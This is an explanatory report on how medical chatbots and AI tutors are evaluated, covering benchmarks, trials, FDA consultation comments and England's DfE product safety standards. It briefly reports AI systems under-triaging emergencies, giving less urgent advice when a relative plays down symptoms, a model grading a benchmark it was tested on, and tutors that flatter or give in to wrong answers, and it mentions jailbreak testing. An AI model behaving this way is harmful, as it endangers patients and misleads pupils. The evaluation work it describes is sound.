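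In April 2026 OpenAI released *HealthBench Professional*, which covers three things clinicians use ChatGPT for at work: advice on a patient's care, writing, and medical research. Physicians wrote the conversations, and at least three worked on each scoring guide. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that GPT-5.4 did better than doctors who had unlimited time and internet access. The result is more impressive because OpenAI had picked cases that were hard for its own models. The doctors may still have been at a disadvantage if they wrote the brief notes colleagues expect, because a points system favours answers that mention everything.

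Both benchmarks stop at the FDA's benchmarking stage. Neither tests what happens after somebody reads the answer.

### When an AI marks the exam

HealthBench has some 48,000 scoring criteria, far too many for doctors to apply each time a new model comes out, so GPT-4.1 applies them instead. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that GPT-4.1's verdicts matched doctors' about as often as doctors' verdicts matched one another's. That is good evidence that the grader is usable. But in the first round, OpenAI had built both the benchmark and GPT-4.1, which was the grader and also one of the leading models being tested, an arrangement the FDA's suggested independence rule would not allow for a device.

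Innolitics, whose clients would gain from cheaper testing, wants the agency to accept AI graders. Doctors might grade 1,000 reports, and an AI trained on their grades would grade the other 9,000. In a 2024 proposal, the firm had engineers and radiologists audit such a grader and required an acceptance rate above 95%.

A grader can have a high overall rate like that and still be useless. Suppose 200 of 10,000 reports contain a dangerous error. A grader that passes every report agrees with a perfect doctor 98% of the time and finds none of the 200. The audit should therefore measure the share of dangerous errors that the grader catches, which requires a good number of reports that contain them. Graders can also share the product's blind spots, particularly if both use the same model. The FDA's summary of its November 2024 advisory meeting lists leakage between models among the weaknesses of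 AI graders. It also describes expert review as costly and subjective, so human marking is also an imperfect standard.

### Simulated cases and the doctors they are compared with

Exam questions supply the relevant facts. In the 2025 version of the Microsoft researchers' study, the AI system or doctor had to gather them. Each started with a short description of the case and had to ask questions or order tests before naming a diagnosis. A language model acting as gatekeeper revealed findings from the published case only on request. For tests the original doctors had not ordered, the model made up plausible results.

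The system, MAI-DxO, solved 85.5% of a set of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while practising doctors averaged 20%. But the doctors could not consult search engines, reference works or colleagues, as they normally would for such cases. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) describes a fairer comparison, published in *Science*, in which generalist physicians had reference materials and scored 36%, against 83% for the AI.

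The better conditions narrowed the gap, but most of it remained, probably partly because of the cases used. The journal publishes them because they puzzled specialists, and a generalist would usually refer such a patient. On more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80% and the physicians 47%. These results are a credible measure of diagnostic reasoning, but they belong to the benchmarking stage because the patients exist only on paper and answer every question clearly.

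Tu, Schaekermann, Palepu and colleagues at Google used actors instead. In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (2025), trained actors playing patients consulted either AMIE, Google's diagnostic chatbot, or one of 20 primary care doctors, in 159 scenarios. Specialists who read the conversations rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 criteria. The study reaches the standardised-patient step. However, everyone communicated by typing, which suits a chatbot but is not how most doctors take a history, and the doctors couldn't examine patients or hear breathlessness in their voices.

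### When ordinary people do the typing

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne, Parsons and colleagues (2026) tested language models with users who had no medical training. They gave 1,298 people in Britain written scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and which of five actions to take, ranging from self-care to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned people to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home.

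| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right next step |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

The people with chatbots did no better than the control group. The models could name a relevant condition, so most of the shortfall must have arisen in the conversation. Many users left out important symptoms. The chatbots often mentioned a relevant condition among several others, and users didn't always pick it out. When two people described similar symptoms of a brain haemorrhage, one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

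Bean and colleagues also had a language model play the patient. The simulated patients did better than the real participants, and their results did not predict well how real people did. A language model tends to describe every symptom in full sentences. The poor prediction is a serious problem for developers who hope to replace human testers with simulated ones. The FDA is considering "virtual patient avatars" for benchmarking and, according to Wilson Sonsini, has asked how makers should account for the difference between synthetic and real data.

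The study falls between a test with standardised patients and a prospective study. Its participants were ordinary members of the public, randomly assigned to groups, but none was actually ill. Someone with a real headache can answer follow-up questions that the scenario doesn't cover, and has more reason to care about the advice. The three models were already old when the paper came out. Newer chatbots ask more questions, which might help a good deal, though only another study with people could show how much.

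OpenAI launched a health feature, ChatGPT Health, in January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi, Hugo and colleagues tested its advice on how urgently patients needed care in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). Clinicians wrote 60 cases, and the researchers made 16 versions of each, 960 in total, by varying details such as the patient's sex or a relative's opinion. ChatGPT Health recognised textbook emergencies such as stroke, but its advice was not urgent enough in 52% of its responses to emergencies. For example, in some cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, it suggested seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It also tended to recommend less urgent care when a friend or relative played down the symptoms.

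This was a rare and valuable independent test of a product on sale, but it was still a benchmark. The 960 responses covered only 60 situations, and the clinicians deliberately included borderline ones, so 52% is not an estimate of the share of emergencies the product misses in daily use. OpenAI objected that the test did not reflect how people typically use the product. The product has also changed since the test. *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), which OpenAI published in June, reports that the company's GPT-5.5 Instant model is better at recognising when someone may need urgent care and at asking for context.

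### How a 5% miss rate adds up

Suppose 10,000 people a day use a symptom checker, and 2% of them have an emergency. If the checker misses 5% of emergencies, the calculation is:

10,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 10 missed emergencies a day

The figure that matters is the share of the 200 emergencies that the checker catches. Only one user in a thousand gets a wrongly reassuring answer, so a maker could truthfully advertise that 99.9% of users don't, even though the checker gives 3,650 such answers a year.

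False alarms need to be counted separately. If the checker also sends 10% of the other 9,800 users to hospital, that makes 980 unnecessary visits a day. With the 190 emergencies it catches, it sends 1,170 people to hospital, and only about one in six of them needs to go.

Estimating the miss rate takes many conversations. A random sample of 1,000 users would contain about 20 emergencies, of which the checker would miss one on average. With 10,000 users and 200 emergencies, a measured miss rate of 5% would have a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the checker could be missing between 4 and 16 emergencies a day. Testers could instead write 200 emergency cases, which is much cheaper, but the measured rate would then depend on how hard they made the cases.

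Whether ten missed emergencies a day is acceptable depends on what those 200 people would have done without the checker. If 30 of them would have stayed at home, the checker gets 20 more people to hospital, but if only four would have, it keeps six people away from hospital. The FDA has asked whether makers should sometimes compare a device with the care patients would get without it, and this seems the right comparison for a consumer chatbot. It is also the hardest to measure, because nobody records who decided not to see a doctor.

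Even a low error rate matters when so many people use a model. OpenAI says more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness each week. Many of them want help with insurance or healthy habits. But if one in 10,000 had an emergency, that would be 23,000 people a week, and if ChatGPT missed 5% of those emergencies, 1,150 people would get no warning.

### Real records and real clinics

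Brodeur, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's o1 model and two senior doctors information from the records of real cases at a Boston emergency department. At the first assessment, when staff know least, the model named the right diagnosis or something very close in 67% of 76 cases, while the doctors did so in 55% and 50%. Other doctors marked the answers without knowing who had written them. The study, published in *Science*, combines the retrospective and adjudication steps. It shows that the model can do well on real cases as well as tidy, made-up ones, although a nurse or doctor had already decided what to write in each record.

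*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness, Adan and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest study in live care, from Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi. A tool called AI Consult, built on GPT-4o, ran in the background of the electronic record and checked the clinician's notes at several points in a visit. It showed green if it found no problems, yellow for advice the clinician could ignore, and red for a possible safety problem that the clinician had to review before continuing. The clinician always made the final decision.

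The researchers compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, where some clinicians had AI Consult and others didn't. Independent doctors reviewed the notes from 5,666 of the visits and found that clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. At first, clinicians left many of the tool's red warnings unresolved, so Penda had to coach them and measure how they responded.

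This was a prospective study in real care, the top step of the FDA's list, but it did not show that patients did better with the AI. At follow-up, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better, a difference that chance could easily explain. Detecting a real difference of that size would take roughly 24,000 patients in each group by the formula used for drug trials, and more because patients share clinicians. Reviewers also worked from written notes. If the tool prompted clinicians to write down things they had already been doing, some of the improvement would reflect fuller notes rather than better care. OpenAI and Penda staff worked on the study together, so an independent team would need to repeat it before a regulator relied on it.

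A randomised trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, tested a chatbot called PreA at two medical centres in western China. The 2,069 patients either went straight to a specialist or first talked to PreA, which took their history and wrote a report for the specialist. Consultations were about 29% shorter for patients who had used PreA on their own, and patients and doctors also rated communication more highly. Because the trial randomly assigned real patients, it is strong evidence that the chatbot saved time. Patients' later health is a separate outcome that would take longer to measure.

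A trial can therefore have the highest-ranked design and still not answer the main medical question. A regulator would have to look at the outcome the trial measures as well as its design. If a tool's maker claims only that it saves time, consultation length is a reasonable outcome, as long as the trial also checks that doctors don't miss more problems.

### Doctors who trust the wrong answer, or ignore the right one

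Many products rely on a doctor to catch the AI's mistakes. Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested this safeguard in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025). They recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course on using AI and checking its output. Each doctor worked through six written cases with a language model's advice available. Half the doctors had sound advice throughout, while the other half had advice with errors that the researchers had deliberately inserted in three of the six cases.

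The doctors given sound advice scored 85% on average, and those given faulty advice scored 73%. They were free to ignore the model and knew that it could be wrong. The errors were more frequent than they would be in a good product, which may have made them easier to notice. A doctor who has seen 200 correct suggestions in a row also has more reason to stop checking than one who has seen three.

Doctors also reject good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo, Hom and colleagues randomly assigned 50 American doctors to use either GPT-4 and their usual references or the references alone. The median scores were 76% and 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

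A test of the model alone would have overestimated how much the doctors would gain, much as it did for the public in Bean and colleagues' study. The FDA seems to recognise this. Wilson Sonsini reports that for some uses the agency would treat the human and the AI together as the thing to test. Such a test should deliberately include wrong outputs, because a very accurate product might otherwise complete a trial without showing how its users handle an error. Researchers can do this safely with written cases or actors but not with real patients, so the lower steps are worth keeping even for a product that will have a full trial.

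### What the FDA cleared in December 2025

On 23 December 2025 the FDA cleared the UpDoc product through the 510(k) equivalence route. Innolitics takes this as evidence that a narrow language-model function can be cleared this way when a clinician supervises it. According to the firm, the language model handles the conversation, while the medical decisions come from a deterministic protocol, which always gives the same output for the same input.

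An insulin service built on this pattern is easier to test. The model asks for the morning's blood sugar reading, and ordinary software looks up the reading in a table that the clinician has approved and returns the dose. Engineers can test every row of the table. The model still needs testing, but because it doesn't choose the dose, they only have to check whether it records 114 when the patient says "one fourteen" and whether it notices when she mentions that she has fainted.

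The clearance is therefore a poor precedent for a chatbot that makes its own diagnoses, but it does show that makers need less evidence if they limit what the model decides. A product limited this way can't help with anything outside its protocol, and users of general chatbots want help with much more.

### How the comments divide over evidence

The FDA took comments on its paper until 19 October 2026. RAPS describes the advice in the more than 500 submissions as widely varied. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) lists patients, health providers and device firms among the commenters. They disagreed about who should produce evidence, how broad it should be, and how much should exist before release.

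Provider groups want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). They are surely right about benchmarking, since a small clinic can't run 13,000 test cases on every product it buys. It is less clear that they are right about clinical confirmation, because Penda's results depended on coaching the staff, and a maker can't test how each hospital will train its staff.

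The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports rigorous evaluation but dislikes the word "competency", which it thinks implies a general, human-like ability. It wants products tested on specific tasks within their intended use, such as gathering information or recognising when a patient needs more urgent care, with a plain account of where they are unreliable. It also asks the FDA for examples of when shadow deployment would be enough evidence. Task-by-task testing suits a product like UpDoc's. For an open-ended chatbot, it could miss uses that fall between the tested tasks, because users don't know where one task ends and the next begins.

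The sharpest disagreement is over when to test. The FDA has asked whether it should accept more uncertainty before release if a maker monitors the product closely afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this approach. It argues that a pre-market study tests one version in one population, months before launch, and can bankrupt a small company before it has sold anything, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. The argument is good for errors that show up quickly and that someone will report, but weaker when the product misses an emergency and the patient just closes the app. The first users would also bear risks that, in a trial, volunteers would have agreed to take.

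Lenz adds that the FDA's device centre has offered a similar trade in earlier guidance but has been reluctant to make it in practice. The agency is already trying a version in its TEMPO pilot, which exempts participating companies from pre-market authorisation while they collect data from real use. MedTech Dive reports that one participant is Limbic, whose AI voice agent gives cognitive behavioural therapy over the telephone.

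Some of this dispute predates the 2026 paper. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that after the 2024 advisory meeting, the device makers' lobby AdvaMed told the FDA that its existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology asked for updated routes to approval. Covington infers from the 2026 paper that the FDA does not intend to create a separate standard of evidence for generative AI. Makers would still have to show that a device is reasonably safe and effective. For a chatbot that patients use alone, the results so far suggest that the evidence should include a study in which patients, or at least untrained people, type the prompts.

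## Testing language models for teaching

An AI homework tutor can give only correct answers and still leave a pupil unable to solve a similar problem a month later. Schools mostly want learning that lasts after pupils stop using the tool, so a test of the tutor has to include problems that pupils solve without it.

Harm from an AI tutor can also be slow. A patient with a missed emergency often gets worse within hours, but a pupil who lets a chatbot do her algebra gradually loses practice and may not find out until an exam. Other pupils may come to depend on the chatbot for company, or tell it about distress that no adult hears of. Trials also need to be larger because teachers, unlike most doctors, work with whole classes, and a tool that changes a lesson changes it for everyone in the room.

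### Safe content, better work and lasting learning

A test of an AI tutor can show that its content is safe, that pupils do better work while using it, or that they know more when they work without it afterwards. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial that measured some aspect of each. The trial tested LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching, on Eedi's maths website with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 from five British schools.

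When pupils got a question wrong, 91 of them received a pre-written hint, and the other 74 chatted online with a tutor. For each chat, the website chose at random whether a human tutor wrote the messages or LearnLM drafted them and a human tutor approved, edited or replaced each one before it was sent.

| Help after a mistake | Correct on a second try at the same question | Correct on the first question of the next topic |
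|---|---|---|
| Pre-written hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM, supervised by a tutor | 93.0% | 66.2% |

Human tutors beat the hints by about 26 percentage points on the question the pupil had just discussed, but by less than 5 points on the next topic. A school that judged tutoring only by pupils' second tries at the same question would greatly overestimate how much they had learned. LearnLM's lead of 5.5 points over human tutors on the next topic is promising, but the 95% interval runs from −1.4 to 12.4, so there may be no real difference. The researchers also did not test pupils weeks or months later.

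Tutors found five factual errors and nothing harmful in LearnLM's 3,617 drafts. If the drafts were independent, the rule of three would put the rate of harmful drafts below about 8 in 10,000. But they were written for 74 pupils, so they weren't independent. The pupils were also doing maths in school hours, so the result is weak evidence about a pupil alone with a chatbot at night. Tutors changed a quarter of the drafts, most often because LearnLM kept asking questions after a pupil had lost patience. The trial is good evidence for a supervised tool, but it did not test a tutor that talks to pupils without supervision.

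### Giving answers or giving hints

A trial in Turkish high schools showed that an AI tutor can improve pupils' work while damaging their learning. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani, Bastani, Sungu and colleagues had nearly a thousand pupils practise maths problems and then sit an exam without AI. One group practised with only their books and notes, a second had a plain chatbot built on GPT-4, and a third had a guarded version instructed to give hints instead of answers.

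Practice scores were 48% higher with the plain chatbot than with books alone, and 127% higher with the guarded one. In the exam, pupils who had used the plain chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI. The guarded version avoided most of that harm but did not clearly improve exam results. A company could truthfully advertise that its tutor more than doubles practice scores, even though pupils who used it showed no clear gain in the exam over those who had only textbooks.

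It isn't clear why the guarded version failed to help. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) suggests that pupils may have lost interest once they realised this version wouldn't give them the answers.

But restricting a tutor does not always help. In *AI tutoring enhances student learning without crowding out reading effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke randomly assigned 334 university students to prepare for an exam with a textbook alone, with an AI tutor that they could use only after reading on their own, or with a tutor available throughout. Access to the tutor raised test scores by 0.23 standard deviations, and students with unrestricted access scored 0.21 standard deviations higher than those with restricted access. A gain of 0.2 standard deviations would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. These students' rewards depended on the exam,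 which may have given them more reason to use the tutor for learning than a fifteen-year-old has when doing a worksheet.

### Strong results in favourable conditions

*AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller, Klales and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI tutor at Harvard with good teaching rather than with a textbook. Each of 194 physics students took one lesson in a class built around discussion and problem-solving, and another with an AI tutor designed for the course. The study randomly assigned which lesson each student took with the tutor. On a test straight afterwards, students had learned about twice as much with the tutor. The result is striking against such a demanding comparison, but it covers only two lessons, a purpose-built tutor and unusually able students.

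Tutor CoPilot gives human tutors suggestions during online sessions, and the tutors decide what to say. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reviews a trial with about 900 tutors and 1,800 pupils, in which pupils whose tutors had the tool were four percentage points more likely to master a topic. The least experienced tutors' pupils gained most. Tutors with the tool asked more guiding questions and gave away fewer answers, so the AI seems to have improved the teaching itself. The paper also describes Rori, a maths tutor on WhatsApp, which raised pupils' progress by about 0.36 standard deviations across eleven schools in Ghana.

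A human tutor took part in both the Tutor CoPilot and LearnLM trials. *When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?* (Langreo, 2026), which describes a Stanford research brief, reports that the human tutor's involvement appears to be a key factor in whether AI tutoring works. This finding is inconvenient for governments and schools, whose main interest in AI tutors is that they need fewer people.

### Two years in Tennessee, and other ordinary classrooms

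Oreopoulos and Low ran a much longer trial in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. Within each school they drew lots to decide which grades would use Khan Academy, a website of lessons and exercises, in daily remedial maths sessions. The website came with an AI tutor, Khanmigo, which gives hints rather than answers. The lottery covered 53 grade groups, 28 with the program and 25 without.

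Pupils assigned to the program gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year on the district's usual maths test, which would move an average pupil up two or three percentiles. The estimated effect was 0.14 standard deviations for those who took part for a full second year. The program may still be good value, because it costs about $15 per pupil per year, while intensive human tutoring often costs several thousand dollars.

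The AI may have contributed little of the gain, however, since earlier research on Khan Academy without Khanmigo found similar gains per hour of practice. Nearly every pupil tried Khanmigo, but the typical pupil sent it no messages on two-thirds of practice days. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Most of the others were one- or two-word answers or clicks on suggested prompts. Any approval based on this trial would have to cover the whole program, because many of the comparison grades also used practice software and the design could not isolate the AI's effect.

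Khan Academy also changed the product during the trial. In January 2026 it made Khanmigo open by default when an exercise loaded. The researchers detected no change in how much pupils used it, but a bigger update could have made the second year a trial of a different product.

Oreopoulos and colleagues ran a second experiment in the same district to isolate the effect of the AI, using a website they built called NUMI. More than 6,000 pupils used it for one lesson. At login, the website assigned each pupil to a version with an AI tutor or an otherwise identical version without one. It also required some pupils to get three answers right in a row before moving on. A week later, pupils took a short test without AI. Among those who had to get three in a row, the AI group scored about three percentage points higher on the first skill they practised, a borderline statistically significant result.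 The gain was small, but pupils had used the tutor for only one lesson. Pupils with AI worked more slowly but recovered better from mistakes.

The University of Maryland had developed an AI assistant for all 40,000 of its students, and the provost asked for a study before releasing it, as Barshay (2026) recounts in *Same researcher, opposite results*. In autumn 2025 a researcher randomly chose 15 of 30 instructors to add the assistant to their courses. The trial covered 2,379 students, according to the abstract quoted in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (Bartanen, 2026). Access to the assistant lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations when the researchers compared sections of the same course. It also lowered use of the university's online course system by 0.90 standard deviations.

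With only 30 instructors, a few unusual ones could change the result a lot, and the instructors knew whether their students had the assistant. But the drop is large, and an ordinary safety check of the assistant's answers would not have predicted it. The provost's decision to test first is about as close as education has come to pre-market approval.

The same researcher studied Goblins, an AI maths tutor, among 6,000 middle-school pupils in Arizona. Those who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar pupils who used it less or not at all. The study did not assign pupils at random, so the difference may arise because keener pupils used it more. Barshay notes that half the pupils reached two problems a week, which is high for school software, but only 6% used it for half an hour a week.

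On 1 December 2026, Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* announced a trial that found AI less effective than one-to-one human tuition. A Xinhua news agency report in Chinese, 东方财富网's *研究：AI辅导学生掌握难题方面表现不及教师* (2026), describes the design. Researchers randomly assigned students aged 16 to 18 at one English college to a Khan Academy AI tutor, a teacher, or a search engine with its AI features turned off. The students then did two 20-minute rounds of hard maths, and the researchers analysed 149 students' answers. The AI may have helped students keep trying, but teachers did more to help them master the problems and to reduce stress. Because students had help while they worked, the trial mostly measured how well they did with that help rather than what they could do later without it.

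### What the Stanford reviews count

*The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, a March 2026 review from Stanford University's SCALE initiative, started from more than 800 papers and found only 20 that measured cause and effect well. AI often improved pupils' performance while they could use it, but the gains could weaken or disappear in tests without it. According to SCALE's *AI is in nearly every classroom*, the OECD's 2026 digital education report reached a similar conclusion and found that the gains sometimes reversed.

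The November update of Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) counts 52 causal papers. Five of the new studies of tools for pupils took place in American schools, where the March review had found none. Walker, Fesler and colleagues say the update covers papers published up to the end of June 2026, so it probably misses the August papers on Khanmigo and NUMI. The evidence has more than doubled within a year, but the 52 papers cover many ages, subjects and products, and most products still have no trial of their own.

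### How many classes a trial needs

Suppose a school district wants to know whether an AI tutor raises maths scores by 0.2 standard deviations, which would be a good result for school software. With the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, the number of pupils in each arm is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.2² = 392

Classmates' scores are correlated, like the results of patients on one ward, so the district also has to apply the design effect. With classes of 25 and an intraclass correlation (the share of the variation in scores that lies between classes) of 0.15, it is:

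1 + (25 − 1) × 0.15 = 4.6

The district then needs 392 × 4.6, or about 1,800 pupils per arm. That is 73 classes per arm, rounded up, and 146 in all. Detecting a gap of 0.1 would take four times as many pupils, or about 289 classes per arm.

Researchers can reduce these numbers by adjusting for earlier test scores, which explain much of the variation in later scores between pupils and between classes. If earlier scores correlate with later ones at 0.8, they explain 64% of that variation. If this holds both within and between classes, the trial needs only 36% as many pupils, or about 26 classes per arm. The Tennessee researchers adjusted for earlier scores and followed pupils over five terms, which helped them detect a small effect with 53 groups.

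Assigning pupils individually, as NUMI did at login, avoids most of the problem. This works for software that pupils use on their own, but not for a tool that changes how the teacher runs the lesson, and pupils without the tutor can still look at a neighbour's screen. Eedi and Google DeepMind are now running a larger trial. Eedi's *Launched* describes a 12-week trial with 1,525 pupils in ten schools, using a standardised maths test to measure learning. *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics*, the trial's registry entry, lists four groups: standard help, human tutors, and two versions of a supervised AI tutor. If the groups are equal in size, each has about 380 pupils, close to the 392 in the example.

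Small trials run by schools would be quicker. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) describes parallel trials of Medly, an AI tutor for GCSEs, the exams that English pupils take at about 16. The trials, in biology, chemistry and physics, compared pupils assigned to Medly with others who revised as usual. Short trials suit a product that changes every few months, but they can't detect harm that takes years to appear.

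Some researchers doubt that schools mainly need more trials. In *AI is exposing the limits of education's 'what works' obsession*, Leaton Gray (2026) argues that England has spent 15 years becoming very good at testing teaching methods but may be answering the wrong questions about AI. On this view, getting better evidence about a tool is not the same as overcoming disadvantage. This is fair, but a school deciding whether to buy an AI tutor still needs to know whether students learn from it.

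### England's product safety standards

England's Department for Education published standards for generative AI products in schools in January 2025. The version of 19 January 2026, *Generative AI*, added standards on cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health, and manipulation. The standards are guidance, mainly for suppliers, and schools can use them when choosing products. They include no error rates or pass marks, so a proposed certification scheme would have to set them. The department does not prescribe tests, so those in the table are suggestions based on general reasoning.

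| Group | What suppliers should do | A test that could show it | Where no accepted test exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Name the users, subject and uses; support claims with evidence | Compare each claim with a trial in the same age group and subject | How much evidence is enough |
| Filtering | Block harmful content through a whole conversation, in different languages and despite misspellings | Long scripted chats by testers posing as pupils of various ages | What suits each pupil's age and needs |
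| Monitoring and reporting | Record chats and alert staff to harmful content or safeguarding concerns | Plant known incidents and count the alerts that reach the right person | How many false alarms staff can handle |
| Security | Resist unauthorised changes and "jailbreaks", prompts meant to get round the rules | Have specialists attack the product, and repeat after updates | Resistance to attacks nobody has tried |
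| Privacy | Explain data use in language that children understand; have a lawful basis for it | Trace where data goes; ask children what the notice means | How well a child understands what sharing data may lead to |
| Intellectual property | Get permission before using pupils' or teachers' work for training | Check data records and contracts | Proof, from outside, that a model never trained on an essay |
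| Design and testing | Test with varied, realistic users, and retest new versions | Repeat a sample of the supplier's tests | How much testing is "sufficient" |
| Governance | Assess risks, handle complaints and publish safety policies | Read the documents and send in a trial complaint | Whether the procedures make pupils safer |

Most of these can be checked with software testing and paperwork. The four newer groups are much harder to check because they concern what happens to the pupil.

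**Cognitive development.** By default, a product should start with hints, ask the pupil for a first step, and show the full solution only after "a genuine learner attempt". It should also report when pupils rely on it to do their thinking. Testers could pose as pupils who beg for answers, and count how often they get one without attempting the problem. They could also paste in a finished essay to see whether the product records it.

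But there is no accepted test for a genuine attempt. Typing "7" just to unlock the solution is technically an attempt, and the Tennessee messages suggest that many pupils would do it. A pupil could also type in an answer from a chatbot on her phone, and the product would probably count it as her own work. The rule against complete worked examples is also debatable, since beginners often learn well from studying them.

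It is even harder to test whether a product harms a child's development over several years. Kenney (2026) reports in *£2.5m fund to study how AI tools are affecting learning* that the government's usual education research body opened a fund in June 2026 to study whether pupils are "offloading" their thinking. The standards already call for suppliers to have experts monitor pupils' development and to publish outcome measures, but don't specify which ones.

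**Emotional and social development.** Products should avoid names, avatars and phrases that suggest a person, such as "I think", except in short, clearly marked role-play. They should not invite pupils to share private matters, and they should have time limits that pupils can't switch off. Testers can count how often "I think" appears in a sample of chats and try to get past the time limits. Researchers have not agreed on a threshold at which heavy use becomes emotional dependence. The length of a chat is not enough to identify it, because a pupil who chats for two hours may be lonely or may be studying for an exam.

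This group may also rule out some features that keep pupils working. The Goblins tutor spoke through a cartoon avatar of the pupil's own teacher, and the researcher who studied it suspects that the avatar helped the tutor reach English learners and pupils with disabilities. In the LearnLM trial, human tutors often edited the model's drafts to add warmth. A regulator would want a trial that compares the same tutor with and without the avatar and measures both learning and attachment.

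**Mental health.** Products should look for signs of distress, such as mentions of self-harm, sudden use at night or phrases like "no one will help". They should direct the pupil to people who can help and, where necessary, alert the school's safeguarding lead. The Department for Education's *Education Secretary speech at Global AI Safety Summit* cites as a reason high-profile cases that raised fears of a link between chatbots and self-harm.

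Clinicians could write conversations at different levels of distress and check each response, much as researchers tested ChatGPT Health with written emergencies. In real use, nobody knows how many distressed pupils the product missed, because the school hears only about the ones it flagged. A product that catches most distressed pupils can still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 5 of a school's 1,000 pupils are in serious distress, and the product flags 4 of them along with 2% of the rest. The safeguarding lead gets 24 alerts, 20 of them mistaken. There is no accepted standard for judging whether that is a good product.

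**Manipulation.** Products should not flatter, deceive, sound more certain than they should, press pupils to conform, or steer them towards paid options. Testers can insist on a wrong answer and see whether the product gives in. They can also compare how sure it sounds with how often it is right, and reviewers can check the screens for tricks that keep pupils online. It is harder to tell encouragement from flattery. "That's a brilliant idea" is on the department's list of bad examples, but teachers often say it too, and sometimes it is true.

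Davies (2026), in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, notes that many of the additions reflect what pupils asked for in a consultation, and suspects that many tools in schools don't yet meet them. The department is also still working out how to explain the standards. The University of Oxford's *Call for Submissions* invites people to send in imagined products and conversations that show what the standards mean in practice.

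### The argument over a pause

The standards came out as the government was planning to put AI tutors into many more schools. *DfE’s AI tutoring plan prompt calls for more research* (Chantler-Hicks, 2026) reports that ministers announced a trial of tools that they said could help up to 450,000 disadvantaged pupils a year within two years. Wealthier families are far more likely to have a tutor. Experts replied that the evidence on AI tutoring was "in its infancy". *Talk to us before rolling out AI tools, tutors tell DfE* (Kenney, 2026) reports that human tutors asked the government to consult them before rolling out the tools, because they feared the tools would lack human oversight.

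Calls to pause the use of AI in classrooms grew in autumn 2026. On 28 September, Hiemstra (2026) shared an open letter headed "Pause the rollout of AI-mediated tutoring in England". By late October, the New York City and Los Angeles school systems had both paused classroom AI. *Why California teachers want a statewide pause on AI in classrooms* (CalMatters, 2026), a guest commentary from December, calls for a moratorium until teachers are trained and the state has stronger privacy rules. Microsoft has made safety and privacy pledges for schools, but Keierleber reports in *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools* that some observers want more.

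One argument for a pause is that AI tutors should face the same tests as other teaching methods. *Written evidence by Dr. Fabio Tollon and Dr. Michał Wieczorek (AIE0099)*, submitted to Parliament, says that schools usually pilot and evaluate new programmes rigorously, while AI tutors are spreading on the basis of commercial claims. It also notes that nobody has long-term evidence on how years of learning with AI affect children's feelings and thinking. After the Cambridge result, researchers again called the evidence for AI tutors "lacking", Tes reported in *AI tutors ‘less effective’ than humans for teaching maths* (2026).

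Opponents reply that a pause in school doesn't stop pupils using AI. Yvette Renteria of Common Sense Media, an American group that reviews media for families, supports a pause for now but doubts that it is enough. In *Pause AI in Schools. But Not Before You Do This First*, she compares bans to abstinence-only sex education. EdSurge's *Does an AI Pause Protect Students, or Leave Some Behind?* (2026) reports that in the group's survey, more than half of teenagers whose school had blocked an AI tool switched to using it on their own device. A pause could therefore move pupils from a tutor with safeguards to a plain chatbot, the version that lowered exam scores in Turkey.

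A blanket pause would also stop tools that have little in common with a chatbot. In *Will Kids Pay the Price for AI Panic?*, Casap defends software that New Mexico uses to listen to young children read and identify early which ones need help. Its risks differ from those of an AI tutor that talks to a teenager every evening, and an approval system organised by use could treat the two separately.

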